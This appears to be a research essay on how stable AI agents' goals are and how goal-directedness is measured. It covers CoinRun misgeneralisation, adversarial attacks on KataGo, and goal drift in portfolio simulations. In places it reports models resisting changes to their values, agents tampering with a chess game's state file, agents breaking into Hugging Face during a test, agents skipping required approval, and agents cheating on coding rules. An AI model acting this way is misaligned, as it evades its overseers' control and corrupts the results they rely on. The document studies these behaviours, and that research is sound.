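A language-model agent's goals are easy to replace on purpose, but they may still last well when nobody is trying to replace them. How well they last also bears on whether the agent is goal-directed at all, since Dung's minimal definition requires persistence in varied situations and under disturbance. A goal can be stable in at least four ways:

- Over a long run, the agent still pursues the goal after many steps. Goal drift is gradual departure from an assigned goal in the course of one run.
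- In unfamiliar situations, the agent pursues the same goal as in training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when it competently pursues a different goal from the intended one.
- Against conflicting text, the agent keeps to its goal although messages, documents or its own record point elsewhere.
- Under further training, the goal survives changes to the network's parameters.

Long runs and conflicting text hardly affect AlphaZero. Its parameters stay fixed during a match, it computes each move afresh from the position and a short history, and it takes no text as input. AlphaStar carries a memory through each match, so it could drift in principle, but its training on whole matches and their results should discourage this. Unfamiliar situations are a much bigger problem for game agents.

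### The coin at the end of the level

An agent trained on a fixed objective doesn't necessarily pursue a fixed goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which ends the level. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

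The reward was correct throughout, but getting the coin and going right required the same actions in training. Both goals therefore earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. In a capability failure, the agent would instead get stuck or run into an enemy.

Agents were much less likely to ignore the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents could find coins anywhere in a level if the coin's position had varied within the rightmost 20% of the level during training. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent also learned to pursue the coin when it kept learning in levels with the coin in new places, even though it received no reward in those levels.

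Langosco and colleagues' agent also had a value network, which guided its training much as AlphaStar's did. This network gave much higher values to the end of a level than to earlier parts, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. It ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, although its value network gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The policy had learned to go right, while the value network had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

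In another of their games, an agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys it had already collected. GPT-OSS-20B was similarly drawn to useless keys in its grid worlds.

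Training sometimes leaves the intended goal undefined. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and the agent could not have learned which from its training.

AlphaZero avoids the simplest form of this problem because its matches have the same rules as its training games, and its search scores finished games by their real results. But it scores unfinished games using learned value estimates, which an opponent could exploit by steering the game into positions that were rare in self-play.

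### A weakness in a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned through self-play and tree search, as AlphaZero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs called adversaries solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary repeatedly played a version of KataGo that was no longer learning, and trained only on its own moves. The adversary could consult KataGo's network during its search.

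The first adversary beat KataGo's network without search in 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game while it was ahead under the scoring rules in use. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It also worked against KataGo without the new rule:

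| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, while the adversary loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo program online. The researcher also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start.

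These defeats are better evidence of a gap in competence than of a wrong goal. The CoinRun agent reliably reached the end of the level, so an observer who attributed that goal to it would predict its behaviour well. No similar goal would explain why KataGo lets its ring be captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. This is what one would expect of a system that is trying to win but badly misjudges the position. With more search, KataGo judged positions more accurately and lost less often.

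The early passing is a less clear case. A player who passes with a comfortable lead normally wins, so the network may have learned to pass when a board looked won, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. But without search the network could act only on learned habits, so its early passing is weak evidence of a different goal.

The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since both the CoinRun value network and KataGo overvalued some situations. It depends on whether an outcome other than the intended one predicts what the agent does across many situations. Reaching the end of the level predicts the CoinRun agent's behavior this way, while winning the game still predicts almost everything KataGo does except how it handles rings of stones.

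### Training KataGo against the attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where this attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against an updated network using 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 simulations per move.

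Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again with later networks and tried two more. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network. Newly trained adversaries beat all three:

| Defence | Simulations per move | Won by a new adversary |
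|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from known attacks (KataGo in May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, different adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences partly worked. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained against. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. But KataGo learned to resist particular attacks rather than the general idea behind them, which amateur players pick up easily. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that only plays equally strong copies of itself has little reason to explore such positions. AlphaStar's league, which includes specialist exploiters, may give better protection, but neither study tested it.

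KataGo's training objective stayed the same throughout, and nothing suggests that its goal changed. If engineers reversed the reward for winning and kept training, they would expect the goal to change too, and KataGo could do nothing to prevent this. AlphaZero likewise has no information about its training and no move that would protect its parameters. A language model might be able to resist such a change, because it can read about its own training and its replies affect how the training changes it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which language models sometimes tried to prevent developers from modifying their values, although they had not been instructed to.

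### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested how well language-model agents keep to a goal over a long run. Each agent managed a portfolio of shares for an invented firm. Its system prompt told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed it towards the other goal, without directly ordering it to switch.

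The main drift score compares the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in two runs:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in suitable shares when left alone and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. Negative scores count as 0.

With a short prompt that only described the goal, all four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was lower emissions. Adding a few sentences that described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. This suggests the agents had partly treated the short prompt as open to interpretation. A human fund manager might also give some weight to an angry email from a pension trustee.

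In a harder test, the agent first had to pursue profit so that it could reduce emissions later, then notice when it had raised enough money and switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, although under the hardest conditions it showed a slight tendency to keep the ones it already had. The other models were also better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones.

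The researchers then tested whether the agents drifted because the goal was far back in the context. They replaced the first phase with a single token repeated until the text was equally long, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies replaced. The agents seem to have copied patterns from their own record, as a pure imitator would in Andreas's account. The evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

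At the end of each run in the hardest version, Arike and colleagues asked the agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave an answer that conflicted with its original goal, but GPT-4o mini usually did, so careless trading can't be the whole explanation, at least for GPT-4o mini.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 2025 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Their prompt stated the goal very explicitly, and none of the newer models drifted in 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

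Some models drifted from their goal when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had gradually stopped pursuing profit, then had the model continue the run for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini that doesn't reason before acting kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

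Here Menon and colleagues measured drift from what the agent currently held:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investments − misaligned investments) / total budget

An agent with 80% of its budget in aligned shares and 20% in misaligned ones scores 0.2, and it can return to 0 by selling the misaligned shares. In the version where the goal changes partway through, many agents invested new money according to the new goal but didn't sell their old shares.

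In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to lower emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude consistently failed to switch, while GPT-5.1, the Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude switched reliably. The goal of the two models that failed was stable in one sense, but it now came from the record of their own actions instead of their instructions.

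The models ranked differently when instructions directly conflicted. When the system prompt asked for profit and a user message asked for lower emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models and the non-reasoning Claude mostly followed the user. This is not clearly drift, because a helpful assistant has some reason to assume that the latest request replaces an earlier one. Resistance to one kind of conflicting text also does little to predict resistance to another, since Qwen3-235B did fairly well with conflicting instructions but inherited drift easily.

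These agents had to choose between only two goals, and the results depended heavily on the task. When Menon and colleagues asked agents to put patients in order in a simulated emergency room, most recovered well from GPT-4o mini's record. The researchers suggest that the simpler task may have made the right action easier to identify.

### Keeping the goal but losing its limits

Long runs also create a problem that a game agent doesn't have. When a scaffold uses compaction on a long record, the shortened version may leave out part of the instructions. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test with 20 project constraints, each mentioned once in a conversation. After one round of compaction, 91% of the constraints survived. After two rounds 62% survived, and after three only 46%. (The paper proposes a rival method of storing information, so it has some interest in showing that compaction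 works badly.)

Compaction, which shortens an agent's context, often keeps the goal but can omit limits on how the agent may pursue it. In one case from *The Missing Boundary* (2026), an agent had to restore a company's service but wait for approval from the person in charge of the release. The shortened context kept the goal and the available fix but left out the need for approval. In the tests, agents never overstepped such limits when compaction preserved them, but did so 87% of the time when it omitted them. These agents pursued their goal as directly as before, with less information about what they were allowed to do, so this was not goal drift in the usual sense.

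Lost instructions don't explain every violation. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex worked on programming tasks under three rules against cheating. Its summaries omitted all three rules in 80% of compactions, but agents began to cheat before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context.

Scaffolds can restate the goal, keep a plan and check the work, but *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a check may reveal drift only after the agent has wasted a lot of effort. Drift is hard to catch earlier because each step can look reasonable by itself.

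### Random errors and systematic errors

When an agent fails at a long task, it may have pursued the wrong goal consistently or made unrelated mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by running the same model on the same task many times. They split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

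Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ from each other. Suppose the correct answer is 0. A model that always answers 2 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 2 half the time and −2 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

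Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. The same pattern appeared in comparisons of shorter and longer attempts at the same task, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent than smaller models' on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones.

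Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. In larger transformers, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that the transformers learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. They expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

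That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while the model improves. If bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance from 0.20 to 0.08, total error falls by three quarters, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper switches between this technical measure and the everyday meaning of "incoherent". *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested, and *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper combines problems with different causes and remedies.

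The Go attacks show why systematic error is different from a wrong goal. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, KataGo's 97.3% loss rate gives an error-incoherence of about 3%. Its failure is almost entirely systematic, yet it seems to be trying to win. A chess player who wants to win but occasionally blunders makes mostly incoherent errors. Error-incoherence is therefore a better measure of whether a system's failures are repeatable than of whether it has a goal.

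Hägele and colleagues say their tasks involved no serious mismatch between the training objective and what developers intended. They worry that with such a mismatch, bias would increasingly dominate as models improve. The absence of a mismatch in their tasks is a significant limitation, because the agent in CoinRun learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

### Preferences that come from training

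A prompt can also conflict with preferences that a model acquired in training. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim that coherent value systems have already emerged in language models. They represent a model's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the model prefers. This requires some consistency, because no set of numbers could describe the choices of a model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues say that in some cases models value themselves over humans.

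Consistent answers to questions about which outcomes a model prefers are only weak evidence that it has goals. A model could learn a consistent ranking from text by people who share it, without acting to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. The answers may also depend on how researchers phrase the question, or on whether the model can decline to choose. AlphaZero has coherent preferences among a win, a draw and a loss, but the fact that it keeps finding ways to win is stronger evidence that winning is its goal.

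Some evidence from agents at work supports a more modest version of the claim, that trained preferences can make some prompt-supplied goals more stable than others. Arike and colleagues found that emails caused more drift when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, qualities that developers try to instil through training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that programming agents abandoned their instructions much more readily in one direction than in the other. It identifies how well an instruction matches the model's values as one major factor, along with environmental pressure and accumulated context.

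### Winning by other means

An agent can also hold to its stated goal too firmly. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents command-line access and told them to win against a strong chess engine. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often tampered with the game without any hint that they should, for example by overwriting the file that stored the position. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

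"Win" normally implies playing by the rules, but these agents acted on a much broader interpretation. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the test was scored, and less by stealing the answers.

AlphaZero can't tamper with a game, whatever its goal is, because it can only choose among legal moves, while separate software updates the board and records the result. The Go adversaries trained to win by any available means, but they could only place stones or pass, so they looked for weaknesses in KataGo's play.

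AlphaZero's record of legal play is therefore no evidence that it would follow the rules if it could break them. Suppose engineers gave AlphaZero an output that changed the stored result to a win, and rewarded it based on that result. It would very probably learn through self-play to use that output on its first turn.

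## Formal measures of goal-directedness

The conclusions about the CoinRun agent and KataGo depended on an observer's judgement of which goal best predicts their play. Several researchers have tried to quantify such judgements. Of the two main measures, one measures how well a goal predicts a system's actions, and the other measures how fully a system uses its abilities towards a goal that someone gives it.

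### Predicting actions from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formalises the intentional stance as a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Given a candidate utility function U, a system is goal-directed towards U to the extent that the assumption that it is optimising U predicts its actions better than chance does.

That hypothesis is too vague to predict anything yet, because a system could optimise U well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore construct a whole range of model players, one for each level of success, and make each as random as its level of success allows. For a single decision, a model player takes action a with probability

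p(a) = e^(β·U(a)) / Σ e^(β·U(a′))

Here U(a) is the expected utility of action a, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β sets how strongly the model player favours better actions. It chooses at random when β is 0, almost always takes the best action when β is large, and prefers bad actions when β is negative. The next step is to find the β that best predicts the real system and compare its predictions with chance:

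MEG = average of [ln p(action taken) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of options. If the system makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

In the paper's main example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and goes one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. A model player with β = ln 2 gives the cheese a weight of 2 and the empty side a weight of ½, so it also goes to the cheese with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8. The average log probability of its predictions is

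0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

For a coin toss it is ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it gets the maximum, 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. (The 80% mouse has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The paper labels the matching model player with 0.8, which is the probability.)

In a longer task, each action affects which choices come later, so the program works backwards from the end to find each model player's policy. The program raises β if the real system gets more utility than the model player and lowers β if the system gets less, until the two utilities match.

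### What changes the score

Doubling all the payoffs doesn't change MEG, because a model player with half the β then behaves identically. A simpler method that kept β at 1 would wrongly make the mouse that always gets the cheese look more goal-directed when the payoffs doubled. Its average log probability would rise from −0.13 with payoffs of ±1 to −0.018 with payoffs of ±2, even though the mouse's behavior was the same.

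MEG is zero for any outcome that the system can't affect. If the mouse's moves don't affect whether it gets the cheese, every policy is equally successful, so the only model player is the one that chooses at random.

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always gets it. They accept this because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They note that one could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance. Without that change, a version of AlphaZero retrained to lose could score as highly as the original.

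The maximum score for one decision is ln n, which grows with the number of options, n. The first stone in Go can go on any of 361 points, so its maximum is ln 361 ≈ 5.89, and further decisions add to this. Because a larger game gives more opportunity to collect evidence, a high score in Go and a low score in the mouse's room don't show that the Go player cares more about its goal.

The score also depends on how many actions serve the goal. If ten of the 361 points were equally good and the rest were worse, a player that always chose one of the ten would score ln(361/10) = 3.59. If every move won, it would score 0. MacDermott and colleagues saw this effect in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid where the player must reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. When they widened the goal from one square to four, an optimal player's MEG fell from 37.8 to 18.9,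 because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of optimisation.

Researchers who don't know a system's goal can search for the utility function that best predicts its actions. MacDermott and colleagues used a small neural network to do this in CliffWorld. The score for the four-square goal was 35.4. The player always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its route better than the real one did. The search can miss the best utility function. For the one-square goal, it reached only 34.3, below the 37.8 for the actual reward.

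In another CliffWorld experiment, a player that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 with respect to the actual reward, and one that did so half the time scored 0.20. The score probably drops so steeply because the model players make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these players were as likely to make a mistake next to the cliff as anywhere else.

For a language-model agent, the utility function has to depend on the instruction. Suppose someone tells the mouse at random either to fetch the cheese or to avoid it, and it always obeys. Its MEG is 0.69 with respect to following the instruction but 0 with respect to getting the cheese, because it gets the cheese exactly half the time wherever the cheese is. Defining utility over a language model's own text would be uninformative, since for any predictable system, some utility function over its actions fits perfectly.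 Researchers would need to define utility over outcomes in the world, such as whether a program passes its tests.

An agent can also get a low MEG score because it lacks ability rather than interest in the goal. Suppose the mouse can't see the cheese and always follows the smell, which indicates the correct direction 80% of the time. If the researcher models the mouse as knowing where the cheese is, the mouse scores 0.19. If the researcher models it as knowing only the smell, it scores 0.69, because it always makes the best choice given its information. This correction wouldn't raise a chess beginner's score, because a beginner can see the whole board but can't work out what follows from the position.

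### Dividing by what the system can do

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure to separate ability from effort. They compare how well a system performs with how well it would perform if it fully used the abilities it has:

score = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

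A score of 1 means the system fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the system's abilities.

Suppose a model has to build the highest possible tower from two of four blocks, which are 9, 8, 7 and 6 cm high. A random pair averages 15.0 cm and the best pair reaches 17.0 cm. Tests show that the model can measure blocks well enough to find the best pair, but its towers average only 16.4 cm, so its score is (16.4 − 15.0)/(17.0 − 15.0) = 0.7. If it measured so poorly that 16.4 cm was the best it could manage, its score would be 1. A model that always built the lowest tower, 13.0 cm, would score −1, although its MEG would be as high as that of a model that always built the highest.

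Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If the model measures each block once, a 7 cm block will appear taller than an 8 cm block about 17% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each block, which takes repetition but little skill, reduces this to about 0.2%.

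To find out what a model could do, the researchers first asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times by adding errors of that size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that looked highest. The average height of those towers is the model's expected performance at full ability. They used the same approach for all four main tasks:

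| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random changes to 20% of its actions and occasional irrelevant text from Wikipedia | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
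| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

### What eight language models did

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested three Gemini models, four fairly recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short only on information gathering and the combined task, but the margins were too small to be certain.

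Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Separate tests showed that the model could have measured more accurately, so the problem was not a lack of measuring skill.

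The scores also differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when tested on that alone, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, so their scores were lower.

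Long contexts can also make models perform worse. To check whether this explained the results, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one within a single context at least as long as the one in the main task. With the partial exception of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the measure captures a fairly general trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

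These results depend on a model trying harder at short tasks than at long ones. A model that took one careless reading in both the separate test and the main task would score about 1, because the researchers would mistake its lack of effort for a lack of ability. They also left out runs that a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Most of these runs came from smaller models, and some might have been the clearest cases of a model ceasing to pursue its goal.

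A low score also doesn't show that the model has no goals, because the score measures only how strongly the model pursues the goal in its prompt. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. Everitt and colleagues compare this to how people weigh any task against saving energy.

### Reasoning models and later measurements

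Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before acting. In their tests, these models often invented the results of their own actions instead of waiting for the software to supply them. The eight models they included are now several generations old, so their scores may be of little use for judging current agents.

More recently, Arghal and colleagues applied a different measure to a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. They compared its moves with the best possible moves, without dividing by what the model could do. Its lower accuracy in mazes could therefore come from weaker goal-directedness or from the difficulty of reading a maze as text. They acknowledge this problem and let the model see the whole grid to reduce it. When they hid part of the grid, even leading models did badly and kept retracing their steps, and it was hard to tell whether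 the models lacked ability or goal-directedness.

Their tests with useless keys come closer to separating the two. In mazes with two equally short routes, the model reached the goal in 75.5% of runs without a key and 71.4% with one. The key didn't make the task harder, since the walls and distances were the same. However, the four-point difference is small.

Reasoning models also make it harder to define full ability, because users can often choose how much the model reasons. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that more effort often raises overall success but can also make a model fail tasks it solves with less effort. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model's highest setting shows its full ability. If a user chooses a low setting, poor performance may reflect the user's wish to save money more than weak goal-directedness in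 the model.

### Agents, devices and causal tests

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had earlier proposed a measure of the probability that something is an agent. The paper describes a device directly by its output for each input, and an agent by what it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior probability of each description with how well that description predicts the observed behaviour.

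Suppose the two descriptions start out equally likely, and something moves towards food five times in a row. If the agent description predicts each move with probability 0.9 and the device description with probability 0.5, the probability of an agent becomes

0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) = 0.95

Describing the system as a device with the rule "turn towards the smell of food" would predict its moves just as well as describing it as an agent, so the result would depend on the prior probabilities given to the two descriptions. Orseau and colleagues demonstrated their method on an object moving around a small grid.

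*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. It proposes testing for this by changing the world and observing how the system responds. For example, a system that always turns left will appear to be seeking food if the food is always on the left, but it will keep turning left when an experimenter moves the food.

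An ordinary thermostat fails this test for agency. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. The commentary *discovering agents* quotes this example and its application to reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent, but most trained agents do not, because they would adopt a different policy only after retraining in the changed environment.

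AlphaZero's search adapts immediately if engineers change the rules in its simulator, but not if they change only the game itself. A language-model agent might adapt better than AlphaZero if it notices the change or reads about it.

MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton's test gives only a yes or no, and that its answer can depend on which variables the researcher labels as mechanisms, even if the causal structure stays the same. But they acknowledge that intervention has an advantage over MEG, because MEG covers only the situations a system actually meets. MEG couldn't have distinguished the two candidate goals in CoinRun, for instance, until the researchers moved the coin.

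Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways a policy could have arisen. The first picks a policy completely at random. The second picks a random reward function and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The score is the probability of getting the observed policy the second way divided by the probability of getting it the first way. If both ways are equally likely in advance and a program estimates a 90% chance that the policy arose the second way, the score is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

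In small artificial environments, the best predictor of a policy's goal-directedness score was whether it stayed in the same state. Policies that scored highly tended to keep moving and to keep more options open. Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B on either every token of a text or only a few random ones, as a stand-in for frequent and rare rewards. A program could tell the resulting models apart from their activations, even on a different set of mathematics problems. This shows that the two kinds of training have detectably different effects on a model, but not that the model trained on fewer tokens pursues anything more strongly.

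### Both measures applied to four players

Nobody appears to have published a score for AlphaZero on either MEG or Everitt and colleagues' measure. Computing its MEG exactly is infeasible because it would require model players for the whole of chess or Go. But the definitions still support some conclusions about how different players would compare.

| Player | MEG with respect to its goal | Score on Everitt and colleagues' measure |
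|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | High where few moves are good, near zero where almost every move wins (reasoned) | About 1, almost by design (reasoned) |
| Exact supervised copy of AlphaZero | The same as AlphaZero (reasoned) | The same as AlphaZero (reasoned) |
| Weak player doing its best | Much lower than AlphaZero (reasoned) | 1 (reasoned) |
| Language-model agent | Depends on including the instruction in the utility function (reasoned) | Below 1 for most of the eight models of early 2025, close to 1 for the best two (published) |

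AlphaZero's score of about 1 on the second measure mostly reflects its design. It runs a new search of fixed size for every move, so it treats a position the same way in a test as in the middle of a game, and it can't reduce its effort because a game is long. The measure is more informative for a system that controls how much work it does, as a language-model agent does when it stops taking measurements.

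Both measures use only behaviour, so the exact copy gets the same scores, and neither measure can settle whether Butlin is right to deny that the copy has goals.

The weak player shows how the two measures differ in practice. Assuming that a player is trying to win helps predict AlphaZero's moves much more than a beginner's, and MEG reflects this. The second measure is better for finding out whether the beginner is trying, but it requires separate tests of the beginner's abilities, and chess doesn't divide into independent subtasks as neatly as stacking blocks does.

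### Does the score depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency requires choices that the system itself doesn't determine. They call a set of these choices a reference frame, which includes where the system ends and its environment begins, which variables count as causes, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

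A goal-directedness score can depend on what counts as part of the system. AlphaZero could score differently with and without its search, as could a language model with and without its scaffold. These scores don't contradict each other, because they describe different systems, but comparing AlphaZero with its search to a language model without its scaffold would be misleading.

The choice of goal is a more serious problem. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to roll downhill. Abel and colleagues also point to the well-known result about inferring rewards from behaviour that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good.

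MEG resolves some of these cases. If every outcome has the same utility, the only model player is a random one, so the score is 0. A rock has only one option at each moment, so its maximum score is ln 1 = 0. Abel and colleagues could correctly reply that the decision to compare a system with random behaviour is itself part of a frame, but this doesn't make the result arbitrary. A car's speed also depends on the reference point, yet once people agree to measure it against the road, they can still be wrong about how fast the car is going. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible standard for choosing between frames, which is close to what MEG already uses.

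Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese, where every strategy is optimal and wandering looks the same as seeking cheese. MEG gives all behaviour 0 here, but they object that 0 is also the highest possible score, so every mouse counts as equally goal-directed. This objection is weak because a grid without cheese provides no evidence either way, and a researcher can add cheese and observe the mouse again.

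They also argue that the method fails when agents influence each other. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best choice for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. The same problem affects agents that play chess and Go, which are also competitive. Researchers can avoid it by fixing the opponent's policy and treating it as part of the environment, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, but the score then applies only to play against that opponent.

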